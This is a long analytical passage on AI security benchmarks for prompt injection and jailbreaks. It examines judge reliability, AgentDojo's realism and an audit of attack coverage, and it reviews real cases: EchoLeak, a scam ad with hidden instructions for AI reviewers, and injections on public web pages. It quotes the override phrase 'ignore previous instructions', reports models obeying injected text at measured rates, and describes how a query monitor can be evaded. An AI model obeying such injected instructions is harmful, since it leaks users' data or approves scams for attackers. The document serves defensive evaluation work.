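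They also had GPT-5.5 rescore 1,892 trials from the main test, and it agreed with Claude Haiku on 84.2% of them. If all the disagreements went in one direction, switching judges would change the success rate on the judged attacks by about 16 points and the overall average by about 9. The real change is probably smaller, since some disagreements would cancel out, but it could easily be larger than the gap between models ranked next to each other.

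Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests, some plain and others disguised by jailbreak attacks. The judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

That finding needs a qualification, because people labelled only replies that yet another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would do better on an ordinary sample. But the labels also show how unreliable the first judge was. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round.)

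False alarms inflate success rates, and the study corrects for them with

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \text{precision}$$

where precision is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. Suppose one attack has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 30%, and another has 60% and 80%. Their corrected rates are 27% and 48%, so the apparent winner loses. Something like this happened in the study. An attack that generates many replies and keeps any that the judge flags had the highest reported rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction. The correction ignores successes that the judge missed, so the corrected rates could be too low.

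The study covers jailbreaks and smaller models, and its error rates don't carry over to COPEX, whose judge receives a specific criterion and a full record of the agent's actions. But repeated attempts compound any judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, the measured success rate after fifteen attempts will be 26% even if none of them worked. Checks on the state of the environment, like AgentDojo's, largely avoid this problem.

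Software faults can lower measured attack success. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for testing jailbreaks, found errors in how existing tools convert text into tokens and format conversations. Some tools searched for attacks among token sequences that nobody could produce by typing text. Fixing such faults raised measured attack success by up to 28% with the same model, data and attack method.

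Running several prompts at once also changed the results. With the standard software, Llama 3.1 8B's output matched its single-prompt output only 19% of the time, compared with 71% after a repair. Faulty software can therefore make a model look safer than it is, while a lenient judge makes it look more vulnerable. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether either has happened.

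### How close this is to a real attack

AgentDojo's attacks resemble real ones much more than those in suites that alter film reviews or exam questions. The attacker has a specific goal and needs no access to the model's weights or scores, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. The agent has to choose tools and take several steps, and the score is based on its actions. But the simulation differs from real conditions in several ways, which don't all bias the result in the same direction.

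| Feature of the standard AgentDojo test | Likely effect on measured attack success |
|---|---|
| The agent is almost certain to read the injected text if it does its task | raises it |
| The wording is fixed and has been public since 2024 | lowers it |
| The attacker gets one attempt per case | lowers it |
| The attacker can't choose where in a tool's output the text appears | lowers it |
| The agent handles one task and then starts afresh | lowers it |
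| The environments hold 136 kilobytes of invented data in total | unclear |

The first row matters because a real attacker has to get the text in front of the agent, and a spam filter or a crowded inbox may prevent that. Birhan and colleagues similarly note that COPEX measures what happens after an attack is delivered, not how often attackers manage to deliver one. In AgentDojo, injections worked best at the end of a tool's output, with success rates of up to 70% against GPT-4o. Some real attackers could arrange this placement, for example when a tool sorts its results by date.

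An attack success rate also gives every attacker goal the same weight. AgentDojo's goals range from sending a harmless email to leaking a security code, so two agents with a rate of 5% could pose very different risks. Even many failed attacks give limited reassurance about rare but serious outcomes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to break a real assistant all failed. If those attempts were a random sample of future attacks, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But a more skilled attacker could succeed more often, and Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

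## An audit of which attacks the benchmarks cover

An attack success rate describes only the attacks in the benchmark. In May 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, published an audit of what public benchmarks leave out. They sorted the attacks in 932 papers into 507 types, then checked which kinds of attack six benchmarks test. The company stands to gain from evidence of gaps, but the researchers released their data and mappings for others to check.

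### From 932 papers to 507 types

The papers date from 2023 to April 2026 and come from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack in each paper, with a description and an example. This produced 6,366 mentions, which the researchers reduced to 2,521 groups by merging duplicates. One attack, GCG, had appeared under 29 names.

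Software then matched each group to one of the 507 types, first by exact name and then by approximate name. Gemini placed the remaining groups by comparing how the attacks worked. The researchers reviewed 161 groups that still had no match and dropped them, mostly because they were too vague or weren't attacks on language models in use. The papers in the collection never mention 106 of the types. The researchers derived these from an analysis of possible threats.

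Experts checked 200 of Gemini's placements and judged 184 correct, or 92%. That figure depends on how strict the expert is. When two experts separately checked 115 cases, one accepted 92% of the placements and the other 72%. Most of their disagreements were about whether a more specific type in the same branch would fit better. In 13 papers that an expert read in full, Gemini found 76 of the 85 attacks, and the nine it missed were all lesser known.

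These errors matter for claims about how much research each kind of attack receives, but they have little effect on the comparison with benchmarks, because the researchers read the benchmarks' documentation themselves.

### Four targets and six techniques

The researchers arranged the types in a matrix. Its four rows are the attacker's targets: getting harmful text past the model's safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, extracting private information, and disrupting the service.

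Each of the six columns is an attack technique, defined by the defence that would stop it. Instructional attacks give the model plain commands, while persuasion uses deception or role-play. Obfuscation disguises a request, for example in code or with a string of odd characters. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound, and indirect injection hides instructions in outside data. Attacks on model internals observe or interfere with the model's workings.

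The main comparison covers HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses 18 attack methods to try to make models carry out 510 harmful behaviours, such as helping with cybercrime. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,054 test cases that plant instructions in the data that tools return to an agent.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
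|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | HarmBench, partly | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench, partly | no types | untested |
| Hijacking | untested | untested | untested | untested | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | no types |
| Information | untested | untested | untested | no types | InjecAgent, AgentDojo (no types) | untested |
| Disruption | untested | untested | untested | no types | untested | untested |

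Together, the three benchmarks cover at least part of 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers two of those six only partly, and leaving them out reduces the count to four. The researchers say that the three benchmarks don't overlap, but their mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells.

To test whether the result depended on their choice of benchmarks, the auditors added AdvBench (the list of harmful requests, not the Advbench suite), JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. None of the three covered a new cell. This was predictable because all three, like HarmBench, test whether a model can be made to produce harmful content. Mazeika and colleagues modelled some of HarmBench's harmful behaviours on AdvBench's. Adding three benchmarks of a different kind would have been a better check.

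Agent Security Bench is a public suite that tests 16 types of attack on agents against 11 defences, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The audit didn't map it, so we can't say whether it would fill any of the untested cells.

### Recounting the cells

Five cells contain no attack types, yet the researchers say that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover one of them, the extraction of information by indirect injection.

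This seems to have happened because the researchers classified the papers and the agent benchmarks differently. They assigned each attack in the papers to a type, and the type determined its cell. The attacks in InjecAgent and AgentDojo didn't correspond to individual types, so the researchers placed them directly in a row and column according to their goal and method. InjecAgent went in the information row because it has 32 attacker instructions that steal data. Similar attacks in the papers probably went under hijacking, as nearly all the indirect injections did.

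Without the five empty cells, the benchmarks touch 5 of 19 cells, or 26%, so the percentage barely changes. But the five touched cells hold 409 of the 507 types, about 81%, and the 14 untested cells hold the other 98.

$$\frac{\text{cells touched}}{\text{populated cells}} = \frac{5}{19} \approx 26\%, \qquad \frac{\text{types in touched cells}}{\text{all types}} = \frac{409}{507} \approx 81\%$$

The researchers give a similar figure, about 80%, but set it aside because the number of types in a cell reflects how much research attention it has received, not how serious the threat is. This objection is fair, but counting cells doesn't measure the threat either. It gives an attack on model internals, which may require the model's weights, the same importance as an injected email that anyone can send. A company that uses a hosted model has little reason to treat the two as equally important.

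### Why neither figure measures protection

A benchmark touches a cell if it tests anything in that cell. The researchers call coverage full when a benchmark has a dedicated suite for the cell or at least five methods in it, regardless of how many types the cell contains. HarmBench's five persuasion methods therefore count as full coverage, although the taxonomy lists 79 types of deception and psychological manipulation.

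InjecAgent has 1,054 cases but only two ways of delivering an attack. Zhan and colleagues made the cases by pairing 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, and they deliver each instruction either as it stands or after one fixed command to ignore all previous instructions. The taxonomy lists 47 types of prompt injection, four of which depend on timing or on information the agent has stored. AgentDojo can't test an injection that waits for a later task, because its agent starts each task afresh.

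The three benchmarks together use about 25 attack methods and wordings. If each matched one type, they would test roughly 6% of the 409 types in the cells they touch. The share could be higher, since one method can produce several types of attack (HarmBench, for example, includes a collection of jailbreaks written by people). But the benchmarks are very unlikely to test anywhere near all 409 types, as they would have to for 81% to be the share of known attacks they test.

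Resisting one attack in a cell also doesn't show that a model will resist the others. Mazeika and colleagues found that no defence they tested worked uniformly well against their 18 methods. The size of a cell depends on how the researchers separated the types. Sixty of the types are catch-alls that each hold at least ten distinct techniques, and splitting them would change the 81% even with no new tests.

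Both percentages describe the benchmarks and would be the same for a model that failed every test as for one that passed them all.

### The missing tests of service disruption

The audit's most useful finding is probably that none of the benchmarks cover service disruption. These attacks slow a system down, run up its costs or make its answers worse. The researchers cite an attack called OverThink, which made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that scores only the answer would record no failure, although the operator pays for the extra tokens. Another attack, ThinkTrap, cut a service's throughput to 1% of capacity with five requests a minute.

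To detect such attacks, a benchmark would have to record tokens, delay, cost and throughput as well as whether the answers are correct. The researchers say none of the six benchmarks records any of these, but they are wrong about correctness, because AgentDojo checks whether the agent still completes the user's task under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues say this score can be read as measuring a form of robustness to denial of service.

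AgentDojo's injections are designed for other goals, though, so any disruption is a side effect, and its scores don't include cost or delay. Giving it partial credit for disruption by indirect injection would be reasonable and would raise the count to 6 of 19 cells, but the gap in tests of slowdowns and rising costs would remain.

### Where AdvGLUE would fit

None of the six audited benchmarks is of the AdvGLUE kind, so the audit doesn't assess AdvGLUE, PromptRobust or Brittlebench.

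The audit classifies degraded answers as service disruption, and that row includes attacks that add irrelevant text or alter mathematics problems. AdvGLUE's distraction attacks look similar. If they belong there, the row has had a public benchmark since 2021, at least for wrong answers. This is an inference from the audit's categories, but it's a good reason not to extend "none of the six" to all public benchmarks.

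Other suites are harder to classify. A spammer who disguises an advertisement wants a filter to mislabel it, and isn't obviously trying to extract information, hijack a tool or disrupt the service. The closest row is safety bypass, but the researchers define that as getting a model to produce harmful text, and the spammer already has the text.

In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) say that many jailbreak benchmarks choose attacks without a principled reason and that well-publicised styles dominate. They warn that changes that preserve meaning, such as deliberate typos, may be underrepresented. They propose classifying attacks by how they manipulate the prompt and sampling evenly across the classes. Their method covers only jailbreaks that fit in a single prompt, so it excludes the injections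 that AgentDojo tests.

### Published attacks and attempted attacks

Even a benchmark that tested all 507 types could be unrepresentative of real attacks, because the matrix is built mainly from published research. Researchers may favor an attack because it is new, easy to automate or convenient to compare with earlier work. GCG appears in 376 of the papers, but that is no evidence that criminals use it often. It uses a model's gradients to search for text that makes the model comply, so the attacker needs the weights of the target or of a surrogate.

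The number of papers isn't even a reliable measure of research activity. Promptfoo hasn't published formal criteria for what goes into its database. When the auditors compared their collection with another survey, it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant papers. The techniques in the other 18 were already in the taxonomy because other papers had cited them. This supports the list of types, but the counts for each type could be quite inaccurate.

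A frequency-weighted audit would use a different calculation:

$$\text{frequency-weighted coverage} = \sum_i f_i\, t_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of real attacks that belong to type $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the benchmark tests that type and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are three types, which make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the attacks on a product. A benchmark that tests the two rarer ones covers two thirds of the types but only 10% of the attacks.

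The hard part is finding $f_i$. The auditors would need a sample of attempted attacks on deployed systems, classified by the same rules as the benchmarks' attacks. Logs and incident reports would be the natural source, but they leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which may well be the most successful. Maple and colleagues' method includes attacks that get a lot of press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners. This brings the selection closer to real use, but publicity is also a poor measure of frequency.

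The shares would also differ between products, since tool hijacking only affects chatbots that have tools. They would change over time as attackers abandoned methods that stopped working. Because a rare attack can do more damage than thousands of common ones, a buyer would want a second version weighted by harm.

A high score on this measure wouldn't make a benchmark fully representative, because two attacks of the same type can differ greatly in the access they need and how much they cost. The auditors would also have to check whether real attackers could carry out the benchmark's version.

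## What attackers of deployed systems know and do

Whether an outsider could carry out a benchmark's attack on a deployed product depends first on what its owner lets outsiders see and do. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry and compared their answers with the access that published attacks need.

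### What practitioners let outsiders reach

The survey covers the six attacks that researchers have studied most. Poisoning corrupts training data to make a model worse, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Evasion alters the input to a trained model, as AdvGLUE and Advbench do. Model stealing copies a model by collecting its answers. Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data, and attribute inference recovers general properties of that data.

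The table shows how many participants gave third parties access to each part of their system. The rows don't add up to 100% because some participants gave other answers or none.

| Part of the system | Third parties have access | No access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Each of the six attacks was possible against at least some of these systems, so Grosse and colleagues don't dismiss any of them. But they found that researchers often assume too much access. An evasion attack that needs access to the model's internals was possible in 4.1% of cases, while one that needs only inputs and outputs was possible in 34.6%.

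The most common arrangement, used by 32.8% of participants, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs. An attacker facing that last group can't search for a weakness by trial and error, so they have to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. A good surrogate may be easy to find, because 48.1% of participants had taken someone else's model and trained it further.

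Query limits are the other mismatch. Grosse and colleagues compared participants' answers with eleven published evasion attacks that work without access to the model's internals. Eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. Far more allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.5%) or an unlimited number (15.6%).

An attack that needs 500 queries can also be used wherever the limit is higher, so this mismatch is smaller than it looks. In total, 24.1% of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries, over half of those who allowed any. The eight attacks would therefore stay within the query limit on about a quarter of the systems. Attacks that needed fewer than 100 queries could be used on up to 44% of them.

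The survey doesn't show whether attackers usually see only a model's decisions, as the Advbench paper claims. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether systems return confidence scores, but dropped the question after pilot tests. They also warn that participants could report only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

The survey's age matters more for language models. Grosse and colleagues collected the answers between April and July 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. An assistant that reads a company's email takes in text from strangers even if they can't query it, so its operator could truthfully report that outsiders have no access to the model while the assistant is still open to prompt injection.

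### When robustness costs more than the attacks

Changing a model to defend against an attack may not be worthwhile, even if the attack is possible. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that it isn't worthwhile for most companies. Training a model to resist adversarial inputs can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

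They set the two kinds of error against each other. Write $A$ for the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ for the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ for the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. Then the expected costs per input are equal when

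$$\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p}_{\text{ordinary model}} = \underbrace{(1-A+z)\,[\,c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\,]}_{\text{robust model}}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = Ap$. In Raff and colleagues' example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, so the robust version is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The actual loss can be much larger. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained one image classifier in the ordinary way and another to resist attacks. On unaltered pictures the first was 93.1% accurate and the second 82.6%. Solving the equation for the ratio of costs shows what would justify a loss of that size:

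$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} = \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}$$

A successful attack has to do about 13 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake if 1 in 100 inputs is an attack, and about 1,270 times as much if 1 in 10,000 is.

It is hard to imagine a successful attack on a shop's product recommendations doing more than 1,270 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. That ratio is quite plausible for an assistant with access to company email, where an ordinary mistake may be a poor summary and a successful attack may leak a confidential contract. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude. Their formula therefore supports their general advice only where a successful attack does limited damage or a cheaper safeguard is available.

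They think cheaper safeguards are usually available. A company can require registration before anyone uses the model, add rules written by people, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, or check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. In one of their examples, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a Chinese tax office's facial recognition and issue false invoices for $77 million. Registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face model.

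Raff and colleagues also rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They consider only two realistic, both of which involve evasion by someone who doesn't fully know the model. AdvGLUE and Advbench test roughly this kind of attack, so even these sceptics consider such attacks realistic. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based partly on how few attacks anyone has reported.

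Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and companies that supply models to others, and for software that attackers can reverse-engineer on their own computers. For example, someone analyzed an antivirus product and worked out which strings of text it treated as signs of a harmless file. Adding those strings to malware was enough to get it past the product. They consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case.

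Their calculation is less relevant to a company that buys access to a finished language model, because the developer has already paid for the training. If two models cost the same and do ordinary work equally well, the buyer loses nothing by choosing the more robust one, even if attacks are rare.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Eykholt and colleagues argue that generous assumptions about what attackers can do have held back the development of defences. In much of the research, an attacker may query the model without limit and ignore any protection that isn't part of the model. A defence then has to be almost perfect and work on the model alone. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM software library either alter the model or filter its inputs. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023.

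One of the attacks they criticise targets software that looks for improper access to hospital records. It assumes that a doctor or nurse can obtain the detection model's internals and much of the hospital's access log. Thirty percent of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. An insider with enough access to get the rest could probably bypass the detector altogether.

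Eykholt and colleagues also tested a monitor that runs outside the model. An attacker searching for a damaging change sends many nearly identical inputs, so the monitor compares each new input with the last 50 and raises an alarm if it is too similar to any of them. They ran 100 attacks on an ordinary image classifier and 100 on a robust one, using a method that needs only the model's outputs. Without the monitor, every attack succeeded, after an average of 63 queries on the ordinary classifier and 72 on the robust one. With the monitor, 24 attacks on the ordinary classifier and 13 on the robust one succeeded before the alarm went off.

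An attacker who suspects a monitor can send harmless inputs between rounds of the attack. With 35 harmless rounds in each gap, 23 attacks succeeded against the robust classifier, and with longer gaps nearly all did. The monitor therefore makes the attack slower and means it requires more inputs, but doesn't stop someone patient. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms on three collections of pictures and voice commands, but these consisted of separate items. People using a chatbot often resend a question with a word changed, which looks much more like an attack.

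Some evidence suggests that real attackers don't use the methods in the research literature. Eykholt and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) on a deployed phishing detector. Attackers tried to evade it with web pages that relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none of the pages used a published adversarial attack.

Security engineers still have an old reason to assume a stronger attacker. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because the details of a system's design tend to leak. Athalye and colleagues applied similar thinking to machine learning in 2018, after showing that most of the evasion defences they examined could be bypassed by an attacker who adapted to them. They urged researchers to test defences against someone who knows how the defence works and can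 query the model freely.

The critics' own examples show how easily secrets get out. The facial recognition company Clearview AI exposed source code and credentials through a badly configured server. The email security company Proofpoint attached its spam model's scores to the messages it scanned, and researchers used the scores to train a surrogate model and get past the filter. Raff and colleagues are right that the Clearview leak was an ordinary security failure and that fixing such failures should come first. But a company that relies on secrecy alone has no other defense when it makes such a mistake.

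Attackers also learn from failure, as the adaptive tests on AgentDojo's defences showed. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

The reply is stronger about knowledge than about the number of attempts, because an owner can't take back a leaked design but can still block an account after its tenth suspicious message. Grosse and colleagues point out that owners can also change such limits, so a security assessment shouldn't depend on them. They found no relationship between participants' knowledge of security and the access those participants allowed, which suggests that owners set many of the limits for other reasons. It seems sensible to assume that the attacker knows the system, then report how often attacks succeed within one, ten and a hundred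 attempts.

These positions conflict less once it's clear what each is useful for.

| Decision | Attacker to assume | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay for a more robust model | the one this product is likely to meet | attack success rate, with estimates of how common and how costly attacks are |
| Whether a finished product is safe enough to release | one who has to get past its account limits and monitoring | attacks on the whole product |
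| Whether a defence works | one who knows the defence and adapts to it | new attacks designed for that defence |

The first row follows from Raff and colleagues' argument, the second from Eykholt and colleagues', and the third from the reply. A static test on a bare model can measure only the success rate in the first row, and only if its attacks resemble those the product will face.

### Attacks on record from 2025 and 2026

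All three cases in the table are prompt injections, and nobody has confirmed that any of them harmed a victim.

| Case | Who was behind it | Goal | Access and effort | Nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | security researchers | show that company data could be stolen | an email to the victim; high effort | AgentDojo |
| Scam advertisement | an apparent scammer | get an AI reviewer to approve it | the scammer's own web page; moderate effort | Advbench for the goal, AgentDojo for the method |
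| Instructions to AI systems on public websites | mostly the sites' operators | deter, detect or steer AI visitors | their own pages; low effort | AgentDojo |

#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs found a way to extract that material by sending an email, without the recipient clicking anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May.

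Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to get past several safeguards in turn, including Microsoft's detector for injected instructions and a filter on links. AgentDojo's injections can also arrive by email, but its standard test doesn't include Microsoft's safeguards, so a model's AgentDojo score would have been a poor guide to whether this product could be broken.

The case also shows that knowing who can query a system isn't enough to tell who can practise attacking it. Outsiders couldn't use the victim's Copilot, but anyone can subscribe to the same product and test attacks on their own copy.

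No one is known to have stolen data through this flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes a June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made it only three days after the flaw became public. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says that attackers didn't reach sensitive user data. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in saying so.

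#### An advertisement addressed to the reviewer

In the second case, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found an apparent scammer's web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes hidden instructions on the page for any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve this one. The scammer used several injection methods on the page, which took more care than pasting in a single sentence.

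Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed advertisement checker. It sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to read its warnings about the trend with some caution.

The scammer had the same goal as Advbench's attackers but gave the filter an instruction instead of disguising the message. AgentDojo tests such instructions on agents, not filters. A benchmark that tested injected instructions on moderation systems would resemble the scammer's attack more closely than either Advbench or AgentDojo does.

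Unit 42 also mentions reports of researchers hiding instructions in academic papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems, and of job applicants doing the same in their CVs. It treats these cases as low-impact or anecdotal. Such attacks take little effort because the attacker only has to add text to a document they were going to submit anyway.

#### Instructions on public websites

The most systematic evidence comes from searches of the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then removed tutorials and news articles about prompt injection from the matches. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

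Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, often in parts of the page that browsers don't display, so most of the people responsible weren't attackers in the usual sense. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, had placed 17.6%, and the other 1.8% were in users' comments. Examples from two other sources brought the total to 15,387. Around 4,000 of these were meant to protect the site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

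These attacks took little work, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. The most common template was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers. A static test such as AgentDojo's is fairly realistic for crude injections like these, which are aimed at any system that reads the page.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied with the injections most often, in up to 8% of cases. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Summarising gives a model little opportunity to do damage, so these rates may not apply to agents that can send messages or make payments.

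A separate search by Google found much the same mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections asked for private data or tried to delete the user's files, but Google considered them crude and mostly the work of people experimenting. The number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages.

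One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading, which would waste their time and computing power. This attack is a form of service disruption, which none of the six benchmarks in the Palo Alto Networks audit is designed to test.

### Attacks that leave no record

A case appears in these records only if someone notices it and then makes it public, and both are more likely for some kinds of attack than for others. Suppose criminals make 1,000 crude attempts and 20 skilled ones, and half of the crude attempts and one in twenty of the skilled ones become public. The record would show 500 crude attacks and one skilled attack, so skilled attacks would make up 0.2% of the record but 2% of the attempts.

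The web searches probably have this bias. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly told the model to abandon its task, but they had searched for phrases of that kind and would have missed instructions in unusual wording. Google used a similar method, and its archive leaves out most social media. Neither search could cover private emails or shared documents, where an attacker seeking a particular company's data would be more likely to put an injection.

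Disclosures by researchers are biased the other way. Aim Labs had every reason to publicise EchoLeak, an ingenious attack on a famous product, while a thief who found the same flaw would have kept quiet. A victim may never find out, or may not disclose it. The absence of known harm is decent evidence that nobody exploited the flaw widely, but much weaker evidence that nobody exploited it at all.

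The same gap affects the case against robust models. Raff and colleagues take the lack of observed attacks as a sign that some kinds are too difficult to be worth attempting, but attacks that succeed unnoticed would also be missing from the record. A company that wants to estimate $p$ for its own product would do better to follow their other advice and have people check a random sample of the model's decisions.
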